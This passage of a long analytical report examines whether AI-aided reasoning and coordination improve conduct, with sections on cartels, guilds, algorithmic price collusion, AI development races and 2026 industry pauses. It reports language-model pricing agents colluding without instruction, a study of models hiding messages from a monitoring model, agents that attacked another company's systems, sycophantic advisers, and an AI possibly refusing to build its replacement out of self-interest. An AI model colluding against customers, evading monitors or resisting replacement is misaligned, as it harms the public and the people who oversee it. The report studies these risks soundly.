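Newer models may well refuse more of these requests. The change in people is more likely to last, because it seems to come from how vaguely they could state what they wanted rather than from how capable the machine was. If a health agency or police force hands decisions to AI agents, its conduct could get worse without anyone's values changing. For example, an official who would never falsify a report might still ask an agent to "improve the figures".

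Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people advice written by either a person or an AI system before a similar die-rolling task. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty didn't make them more honest, and the source of the advice made no difference. The AI advice came from an early model, and a longer conversation with a better one might do more good.

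*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up, and rated its answers more highly. The researchers measured intentions, which may differ from actions. Still, if customers prefer an adviser that excuses them, companies have a reason to sell it. A coach that asked awkward questions might make people less sure they were right and more willing to make up, but it might also lose them as customers.

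### Which predictions hold up

People who spend their lives on ethics don't stand out morally, as they should if understanding improved values strongly and in general. There is more support for a weaker effect. After the students at Riverside heard a good argument about one subject, they changed what they bought, as a group, for at least several weeks. The change was small, and the film may have produced much of it.

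The view that competence rises while aims stay the same explains more of the results. It predicts that groups will pursue their own interests more effectively, and that intelligent players will cooperate when cooperation pays. It can also explain the meat experiments, if the students already disliked cruelty. It explains the ultimatum game less well, because people who reject an unfair offer already care about something besides money, and groups seem to care about it less. Discussing a decision may change which of their motives people act on.

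The claim that reasoning mainly produces excuses has lost much of its best-known support, since numerate partisans aren't reliably more biased than others. People do seem to accept an excuse when offered one, as with the dial between accuracy and profit or the flattering adviser. But accepting an excuse takes no particular skill in reasoning, and it depends heavily on how companies design their products.

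We can't infer from these experiments how a whole society's values would change over decades. Most of the games involve strangers and small sums of money, and people may behave differently towards neighbours, or when their jobs are at stake. Even the meat experiments, which tracked real purchases, involved only small sacrifices. A student at Riverside gave up a few chicken sandwiches, far less than a South Carolina planter stood to lose from abolition.

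## Whether better coordination harms those left out

In the repeated games that intelligent players handled well, cooperation made both players richer and harmed nobody else. Agreements outside the laboratory usually affect other people too. When five cement companies cooperate by not undercutting one another, their customers pay higher prices. AI tools that make every kind of agreement easier to reach could still leave society worse off, because some of those agreements will harm outsiders.

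### What a cartel takes and what it destroys

Suppose cement costs 20 a tonne to make, and at a price of *P* customers buy 100 − *P* tonnes. If the companies compete hard, they push the price down to 20, sell 80 tonnes and only cover their costs. If they agree to charge 60, they sell 40 tonnes and earn 40 on each, for a total profit of 1,600, which is the most they could make at any price.

The customers pay an extra 40 for each of the 40 tonnes they still buy, and this 1,600 goes to the companies. They also stop buying another 40 tonnes, each worth between 20 and 60 to them. On average those tonnes were worth 20 more than the old price of 20, so the customers lose a further 800, which nobody gains.

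| | At a price of 20 | At a price of 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' profit | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| Customers' benefit (what the cement is worth to them, minus what they pay) | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,400 | −800 |

In this sum, a pound is equally valuable to everyone. Someone who thought the companies' owners deserved the money more could still approve of the cartel, but only if they valued each pound the owners gain more than one and a half times as much as a pound the customers lose.

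In principle, the customers could pay the companies 2,000 to keep the price at 20, and both sides would be better off than under the cartel. An AI negotiator acting for every customer might be able to arrange this, though the payment would give other companies a reason to threaten cartels of their own. Customers would do much better if the law banned the agreement, but somebody has to push for such a law and get it enforced.

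### Which groups find it hard to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act together for a shared benefit. A lower price, for example, helps every customer, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each would rather leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to act alone, and the others can see who isn't helping. A large group usually has to compel its members to contribute or give contributors something that others don't get.

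Suppose the cartel earns the five companies 320 each and costs 2,400 customers 1 each. Setting up the cartel costs each company 50. Each customer would have to spend time worth 2 to learn about the cartel, find the other customers and agree on what to do. So only the companies organise. Now suppose AI tools cut everyone's organising costs by 90%. The companies save some money but do no new harm, since they already had a cartel. The customers can now organise for 0.20 each, or 480 altogether, and avoid losing 2,400.

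Cheaper coordination helps the outsiders here because the insiders were already well organised. But if twenty small companies shared the same market, each would gain only 80 from a cartel. They wouldn't form one if coordinating cost each of them 100, but they would if it cost 10. The new danger therefore comes mostly from insiders who are slightly too numerous or quarrelsome to work together today.

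Cheap organising doesn't eliminate free-riding either. A customer who stays at home saves her 0.20 and still gets the lower price if the others succeed. Software could collect pledges that take effect only once 2,000 people have signed, so that nobody wastes money on a campaign with too little support, but she may still expect 2,000 others to sign without her. The law can deal with this better, for example by including every customer in a lawsuit unless they opt out. Some outsiders, such as caged hens and people not yet born, can't organise at all and need others to speak for them.

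Different AI tools favour different groups. A facilitator helps large groups most, since five executives can easily meet without one, while a confidential auditor is more useful to a small cartel whose members may cheat.

### Guilds

*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) argues that European guilds and rulers worked together to take money from everyone else. A guild was an association of people in one trade, usually with the exclusive right to practise it in a particular town. Rulers enforced the guilds' monopolies, and the guilds gave them a share of the profits. In 1711, for example, the state of Württemberg closed a widow's village shop after a retailers' guild complained about her.

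In *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, Ogilvie (2020) draws on more than 17,000 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. Fewer than 1% of guilds admitted women as masters, the full members who could run a workshop. Becoming a master cost 276 days of a labourer's wages on average, and masters' sons paid less than half as much as other local applicants. Across 47 towns, masters made up 36% of household heads and 8% of inhabitants.

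Where records allow a comparison, guilds charged about 47% more than the competitive price. In the cement example, a 47% increase would cost customers about 708 and give sellers about 664, for a net loss of only 44. That calculation leaves out much of the harm to society, because it counts neither the women who could have been good weavers but had to work as maids, nor the money guilds spent on lobbying. In a sample of 43 guilds, lobbying took the equivalent of 1,759 days of a master's wages per guild in an average year.

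Other historians think guilds would not have lasted for centuries unless they were useful. They may have enforced contracts, guaranteed quality and trained apprentices. Ogilvie accepts that the public sometimes benefited, but thinks guilds generally did what was best for their members. *A review essay on The European Guilds* agrees with her book that they mainly served members at other people's expense. It is harder to show how much they held back whole economies. Countries with strong guilds tended to be poorer and to grow more slowly, but Ogilvie warns that many of them also had grasping landlords and warlike governments.

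Her evidence also casts doubt on the hope that outsiders will be safe once more people can organise. In some towns, craftsmen won seats on councils that nobles and rich merchants had controlled, which gave many more people a say. The craftsmen then used their power to shut out women, Jews, migrants and labourers. The nobles had been no kinder, but they had little reason to stop a poor woman from weaving, whereas the craftsmen saw her as a competitor. Guilds kept prices high and wages low even in towns where they included 60% to 80% of householders.

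### Clubs and the Nazi Party

People can also use ties they formed for harmless reasons to organise something terrible. In the 1920s, Germany had a great many choirs, gymnastics societies and rabbit-breeding clubs. Many social scientists have thought that such clubs protect democracy, because members learn to trust one another and work together. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested whether these clubs also helped the Nazi Party recruit.

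The researchers used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs in 229 towns, leaving out political and religious associations. They then compared the number of clubs per person with how quickly people joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, which they estimated from a sample of its membership cards. In towns with more clubs per person than the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined, compared with 28 per 1,000 in the other towns. After the researchers allowed for population and the shares of Catholics and manual workers, a club density one standard deviation higher was associated with a rate of party entry a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

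The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment also held for chess, hiking and music clubs, so it can't be explained only by veterans' clubs attracting people who already had Nazi sympathies. It held both for exclusive clubs, which the political scientist Robert Putnam had argued may do harm, and for clubs that bring different kinds of people together, which he had argued should always do good. The link was strongest before 1929, when the party was small and most people had never met a member. A party member in a choir could win over people who would never have gone to a rally.

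Towns with many clubs may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. To reduce this problem, they used records of club gymnasts and singers from the 1860s, long before the Nazi party existed. Towns with more of them had more clubs in the 1920s, and more people there joined the party. This method gave estimates of the clubs' effect two to four times larger than the simple comparison did, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only towns in the same state. The method also assumes that the early clubs affected Nazi recruitment only through the later ones. In support of this, places with more early clubs didn't vote more for nationalist or xenophobic parties between 1890 and 1912.

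The link between clubs and recruitment depended heavily on state government. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by how long governments and parties stayed in office and how much of the time at least one of the main democratic parties was in power. They treated Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns.

| Towns in | Change in party entry, in standard deviations, when club density rises by one standard deviation |
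|---|---|
| Less stable states | +0.44 |
| Prussia | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| More stable states | −0.02 (could be chance) |

Prussia's government had banned many Nazi and Communist demonstrations, acted against both sides' paramilitary groups and stopped Hitler from speaking there for long periods. Its constitution also made it hard to remove a government without agreeing on a replacement. These measures may explain why clubs mattered less for recruitment, but the stable and unstable states also differed in other ways. Only 106 of the towns compared were outside Prussia.

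Satyanath and colleagues find that only the Nazis benefited from a dense network of clubs, although the democratic parties could have recruited in the same choirs. This is evidence that better coordination doesn't help every cause equally. Strong institutions seem to have limited the damage, but they needed protection themselves, as Prussia's did in July 1932, when the national government removed the state's government in a coup.

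### Software that keeps prices high

Until recently, companies that wanted to fix prices had to talk to one another, which left evidence for investigators. Pricing software may make that communication unnecessary. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported simulations in which two or more sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for several rounds and then slowly raised them again.

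The threat of such a price war can keep prices high, just as the threat of retaliation kept players cooperating in the repeated games. Suppose two sellers split the cartel's profit of 1,600 a week. By charging slightly less, one seller can take nearly all 1,600 for a week, but a permanent price war then eliminates both sellers' profits. If each values every week's profit at 90% of the previous week's, keeping the price high is worth 800 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8,000 to each, so neither undercuts. A seller who values next week's profit at less than half of this week's would undercut. With five sellers, each gets 320 a week, so all of them would have to value next week's profit at 80% or more of this week's to keep the price high.

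The least patient seller can therefore break up a cartel. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the same prediction for AI agents that differ in patience, and describes a simulated market for testing it. If the prediction is right, a market with many kinds of pricing agents may be safer for customers than one where every company uses the same kind.

#### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations spread from 2017. Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9% where they had competitors, and by 28% in markets with two stations. With a 28% rise, a station that had kept 8 cents a litre would keep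 about 10. Assad and colleagues also found that margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted the software.

This last finding makes collusion more likely than the main innocent explanation, which is that the software helped stations predict demand. If that were the reason, the first station to adopt it should have gained too. Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. But the figures come from a 2020 working paper, and nobody randomly assigned the software to stations.

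#### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long, expensive training, and competitors can exploit them, whereas language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. Each model was instructed in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. It received every price after each round, but it couldn't communicate with its competitor and wasn't told that the competitor was also a machine. The models soon charged well above the competitive price.

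Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the companies using it earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would. The other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, and it led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. A manager could easily write the first version without meaning to fix prices.

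The researchers also looked at why the models kept prices up. Models that charged more wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a passage that warned against a price war, and resumed the simulation. The model then charged substantially more. Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version that the main results also hold when the two companies use different kinds of pricing agent, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

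They compare these results with a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers undercut competitors, started more price wars and earned less. Customers benefited from the weaker managers' mistakes. Giving every manager a good AI adviser would probably make the companies more competent at keeping prices high, which would leave their customers poorer.

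These experiments don't show how common machine collusion is, because they use simple markets with few sellers, and a real company may face new competitors or customers who can bargain. But companies are adopting AI pricing. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that companies which adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. Several airlines have recently started using generative AI for pricing.

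Customers may also use AI agents to compare offers and refuse bad ones, but those agents could themselves be exploited. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on a market in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI agents. Customers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other.

### Does cooperation do more good than harm?

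*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposes a research field on helping people and machines cooperate, acknowledges that better cooperation can harm those left out. Its examples include criminals who use online reputation systems to find reliable partners, and countries that threaten their rivals more as they become more united. It also points out that societies already forbid many kinds of cooperation, such as sharing answers in an exam.

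Skills that help people cooperate can also help them coerce others. A negotiator who understands what the other side fears can reassure or threaten them. If she can commit to keeping a promise, she can also commit to carrying out a threat. Coercion would be hard to remove altogether, because many good agreements depend on punishment. A builder signs a contract partly because a court can make the other party pay.

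The paper nevertheless proposes that large, widely shared gains in people's ability to cooperate tend to do good overall. One argument is that cooperation by definition benefits the people who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may not occur. But the harm can exceed the benefit, as in the cartel, where the companies gain 1,600 and the customers lose 2,400. The argument therefore depends on such agreements being rare or small compared with harmless ones, which the paper treats as an open question.

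Another argument is that when everyone gets better at coercion, their gains cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. Two chess players who both take lessons, for example, remain evenly matched. The argument is fairly convincing for rivals of similar strength. It doesn't apply to a prisoner whose guards have become better at making threats, because the prisoner has no comparable gain to offset theirs.

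The paper's third argument is that, historically, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small, parasitic ones. Cells joined to form animals, and tribes joined to form cities and then states. But a group can succeed by treating outsiders badly, and an empire that conquers its neighbours also counts as a larger cooperative group. The trend suggests that many outsiders eventually become insiders, but it is much weaker evidence of how they fared in the meantime, or of how animals fare, since no state has admitted them as members.

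The hypothesis only covers gains that many people share. If a few companies or governments get strong coordination tools first, the paper gives no reason to expect a good result. It suggests looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Contracts that bind all parties may be safer than devices that let one party commit itself alone, since that party could use the device to make a threat. Such contracts would protect the people who sign them, but not necessarily anyone else. Five cement companies, for example, could sign one to fix prices at their customers' expense.

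### Catching cartels and organising victims

Defenders of coordination tools reply that outsiders and regulators can use AI too, and there is some evidence that it can detect old-fashioned cartels. In 2019 the economists Martin Huber and David Imhof reported that machine-learning models using patterns in the bids could tell rigged from honest tenders in Swiss construction more than 80% of the time. That isn't accurate enough to convict anyone. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the model classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it will flag 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones. But investigators who start with those 230 will find rigged tenders about three and a half times as often as if they had picked at random.

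Software that keeps prices high without any agreement is harder to act against. In 2015 the US Justice Department prosecuted a man who had agreed with other poster sellers on Amazon to fix prices and had written code to carry out the agreement. In 2024 it sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data which its software used to recommend rents. RealPage settled in 2025. In both cases the government could point to something people had done together. When two models separately learn to avoid price wars, there may be no such joint act, and Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover them.

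An investigator can at least run a machine again. She could put a company's pricing agent in a simulated market, lower a competitor's price and see whether the agent retaliates, or change its instructions and compare the results. Fish and colleagues have done this in the laboratory. They also quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was describing what companies should expect from prosecutors, and courts may not have accepted that position.

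Access to the software has to be confidential for this to work. If companies published how their pricing agents responded to competitors, other companies could use the information to coordinate. A regulator who reads the agents' messages may also miss hidden ones. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model tried to hide a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model monitored it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18% of the time. Both models are now obsolete, but the better model succeeded more often even though its monitor was also better.

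There is much less evidence that AI helps victims organise, and the nearest good evidence concerns social media. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests of 2011. They estimated that 10% more users in a city led to about 19% more protesters, and concluded that VK had made it easier to coordinate rather than turned people against the government. Olson's theory would predict this if organising a large, scattered group became easier. But facial recognition seems to have weakened protest in China, so technology may make it easier both for people to gather and for the government to arrest them.

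Nobody has shown an AI facilitator or negotiator helping scattered customers break a cartel. The tools may be good enough to try, but someone has to pay for them. In the cement example, each company would pay up to 320 for a tool that held the cartel together, while a customer would pay at most 1 for a tool that broke it up. Sellers of such tools will therefore find it easier to make money from the cartel, unless a public agency or charity buys the tools for the customers.

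## Whether better foresight slows dangerous technology or speeds it up

Developers of a dangerous technology may benefit everyone by agreeing to hold back, even though five cement companies that do the same hurt their customers. Whether the developers want to hold back depends partly on what they can foresee. Suppose two governments learn from an accurate forecast that a new way of editing viruses could cause a pandemic, and that whoever masters it first will have a weapon nobody else can match. A government that fears the pandemic will restrict the research, while one that wants the weapon will fund it. Better reasoning also speeds up the scientists' work, whichever government employs them.

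### Abler people and faster progress

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that technological and economic progress has greatly improved people's lives, and he expects faster progress to help people for the next few generations. He doubts that faster progress does much for the very long run, because growth must eventually level off. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have let the people of the time live much better, but history would have continued as before, a century early. People create nearly all the problems that could permanently ruin the future, so faster progress brings both the problems and the solutions sooner.

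One reader replied that the timing of asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions doesn't depend on human progress, so a more advanced society has a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put such risks at less than 0.01% a year. The reader pointed out that even this adds up to nearly 10% over a thousand years. But speeding up progress by ten years would avoid only about ten years of the risk, or 0.1%. A modest change in how people handle their own inventions could easily affect their chances of survival by more than that.

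Christiano therefore cares most about how quickly people learn to solve problems compared with how quickly they create them. He still ranks better collective decision-making, and probably higher intelligence, above other ways of making people more productive. He also thinks understanding where AI is going is probably more important than getting there sooner.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses cognitive enhancement and says that most of his remarks also apply to other ways of improving individual or collective reasoning. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) sets out the arguments for and against enhancement. Enhancement is itself one path to superintelligence, which is a reason to slow it down. But it could also help people solve the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligent system does what its makers intend.

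Bostrom thinks the net effect of cognitive enhancement depends on what kind of preparation a danger requires. Suppose a future weapon will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. People may need decades of experience to learn to live in peace, and if cleverness doesn't shorten that process, enhancement only brings the weapon sooner. He thinks controlling superintelligence is different because it takes foresight and theory, and people can't safely learn from a first failure. He expects enhancement to help with control more than with building AI, which relies more on experiments. More capable people should also be more likely to notice the control problem in time. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least with regard to the risk from superintelligence.

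As with the pathogen tool and the vaccines, speeding everything up equally wouldn't change whether superintelligence or a way to control it arrives first. If building superintelligence would take 25 years at today's pace and solving the control problem would take 30, better reasoning would have to speed up work on control more than 1.2 times as much as work on building for control to be solved first.

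This argument is weaker if making AI safe mostly requires engineering and practice. When Anthropic delayed a new model in late 2026, it spent part of the time fixing more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and isolating the computers that train its most sensitive models, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Cleverer staff would probably do that work faster, but there is no obvious reason they would speed it up more than they would speed up building the model.

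Bostrom also describes, but does not endorse, an argument for starting dangerous research as early as possible. The argument assumes that society won't prepare until a large project is under way. An early project would start from more primitive technology and so take longer, leaving more time to prepare. Good collective foresight would undermine this argument, because people who took forecasts seriously could start preparing before any such project began.

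### A race between two teams

Competition may lead people into a danger even when they all understand it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a simple race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, *c* | How good a team is at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ* |
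| Safety, *s* | How careful the team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| Score, *c − s* | The team with the highest score builds its AI first |
| Enmity, *e* | How much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are likely to do.

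In a race between two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's, so the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety to 90% would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of building a working AI would fall slightly, to 49%.

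If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. For example, a team with a capability of 1 chooses 50% safety and scores 0.5. That score beats half of its possible rivals, and its AI then has a 50% chance of working, so its chance of success is 25%. At 80% safety it would rarely win, and at 20% safety it would often win and cause a disaster, so either choice would lower its chance of success to 16%. Weak teams take the most risk, and the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of teams is a third.

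If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team would give up all its safety to win, because it regards losing as no better than disaster. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its level of safety is no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.2 allows 20% safety, and a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
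|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

So information about rivals makes an uneven race safer and a close one much more dangerous. Here the added danger is larger on average, but that depends on the values chosen for enmity and capability. If we lower enmity to 0.5 and let capabilities vary only between 0 and 0.5, making everything public reduces the risk to 67%, from about 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

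Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity always makes the race safer and more teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two in the original example, the risk is 60% even if no team knows any team's capabilities, and about 67% in the other two cases. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Keeping capabilities secret can help in some races, but they warn that secrecy can also destroy the trust an agreement needs.

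In the safest case, teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. It describes today's companies less well, because they release several models a year and can compare them.

### When openness makes a race safer

In this race the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this by adding "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead improves a country's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time. At 6 it wins about 65% of the time, and at 50 it wins over 99% of the time.

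When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a country little, and countries generally take fewer risks. In a public race, two countries that know they are close in capability quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls, because neither can gain much by being reckless. In a secret race, a weak country becomes more careful only slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness rises above about 6.

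They illustrate the effect of openness with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence could not check this, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country hurried to build missiles. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Credible information would probably have slowed that race.

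The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik sped up the American satellite programme. President Eisenhower had given it low priority until the launch showed publicly that the two countries were close rivals. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, did not start a race.

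Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is also partly about false information, since Khrushchev was lying. But it gives a practical reason to value the open-source intelligence tools described earlier, which might have exposed his lie in months instead of years. The same tools could have revealed South Africa's programme and perhaps started the race that secrecy avoided.

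Forecasts about the technology can also change how decisive a race seems. If two governments learn from an AI forecaster that next year's training run will settle which of them leads the world, each has a stronger reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk in this way. An accurate forecast could add the same risk if the race really were that decisive.

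Hostility between rivals also affects whether they deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country isn't very capable, the trailing country holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A tool that helps rivals understand each other could therefore make the race safer if it showed them that losing would be bearable.

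### Knowing the danger

These models are about what teams know of each other, and every team in them knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. In practice, the size of that danger may be the most important thing developers don't know. People who hope foresight will make leaders cautious are mostly thinking of foresight about this danger.

We can add this kind of ignorance to the two-team race. Suppose both teams believe that skipping every precaution carries only a 10% risk of disaster, when it actually makes disaster certain. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, or each knows only its own, both will skip every precaution, because skipping each one seems to add little risk and makes winning more likely. Learning the true risk would reduce the chance of disaster from 100% to zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and to a third if each knows only its own.

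If all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, however, knowing the truth about the danger leaves the average risk at 42%. The weaker team would already risk anything to avoid losing, so the leader can still take only the precautions its lead allows. If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly, so knowing the truth cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

A forecaster who wants to slow a race should therefore usually publish what is known about the danger, and be more careful with estimates of who is ahead. Forecasters can't always separate the two. A report that a rival's new model has learned to design viruses is a warning about the technology, but it also reveals how far the rival has got. The argument about unforced errors is also limited, because correcting a belief about the danger helps most when the competitors don't hate or fear each other too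 much.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

Many leaders of AI companies in 2026 publicly described the danger while competing in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Since the companies can test each other's released models, this resembles a close public race, in which the leader is most likely to lose its lead by being careful.

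The AI companies' behaviour was mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer promised to stop when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In August, OpenAI paused some training after its agents had attacked another company's systems, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training.

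On 19 August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the situation to a motor race in which officials wave a yellow flag and every driver has to slow down. But he also noted that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). In September, Amodei called for the industry to control its pace, and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

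The best evidence that awareness can change behaviour came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay would last until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it went further. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

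A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company that leads by only three months, because it gives up about half its lead. The race models suggest that a narrow leader with bitter rivals should speed up, so perhaps the companies are less hostile than in the models' worst case, or don't expect the next AI model to decide the race. But smaller experiments continued during the delay, which made up for some of the lost time. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for its motives, and a reputation for caution may be good for business. The company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement.

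A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI systems could become. They proposed these limits for everyone and did not propose a pause of their own. Amodei also said that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. His proposed principles for legislation include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors on their own.

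So awareness without a binding agreement led to real but short delays, and companies chose when they ended. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040. No company could achieve that by pausing its own work.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that many people exaggerate the risk that a law slowing American AI companies would let China take the lead, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new ideas to copy. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right,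 the United States could slow the leading companies without first reaching an agreement with China. But the estimate may be wrong, and Chinese developers might make more discoveries themselves once they had less to copy.

### AI advice as a brake

Some people hope that AI advisers will help stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that people lose control of the process. Governments and companies would ask them to analyse policies and simulate the results. If a plan were likely to cause an intelligence explosion, a well-calibrated adviser should notice and recommend against the plan. The adviser would need to be very capable and reasonably trustworthy, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

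Wei Dai has suggested that strategically competent AI systems might realise that they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build their successors safely, and might help people arrange a pause. David Mannheim, another writer on AI risk, points out that an AI system that builds a better one is creating its own replacement, so it may have a selfish reason to refuse. That could make it cautious, but it would also make its advice less credible, because ministers may wonder whether it is protecting humanity or itself.

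Even supporters of the idea expect problems. A company that makes money from faster AI has a reason to train its models not to raise concerns about AI development. An adviser prone to flattery could also encourage an ambitious leader. Supporters want advisers to behave more like doctors, who serve a patient's health rather than every wish and also have duties to the public. Nobody has settled how to balance those duties.

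Different groups may also listen to different advisers. Suppose five companies are each independently 90% likely to get a sound warning and follow it. The chance that all five do is about 59%, and one reckless company may be enough to cause the disaster or start a new race. Supporters propose testing how well advisers reason and giving them a shared body of evidence, but a company that dislikes the conclusions could ignore the test results and the evidence.

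Wei Dai also worries about the order in which AI abilities develop. Strategy offers much less feedback than programming, so a model might need to be much more capable in general to learn it well. Trying to build a wise adviser could therefore speed up the development of the powerful AI it was supposed to warn about.

#### Is advice or agreement scarcer?

Advice alone can stop a race only if it changes what the competitors want to do. Suppose two leaders each choose whether to race or wait, and an AI takeover is worth 0 to both. The table gives the value of each outcome to one leader, depending on how likely she thinks a takeover is if anyone races.

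| Outcome | No risk | 10% risk | One-third risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She races and her rival waits | 12 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Both race | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| She waits and her rival races | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |

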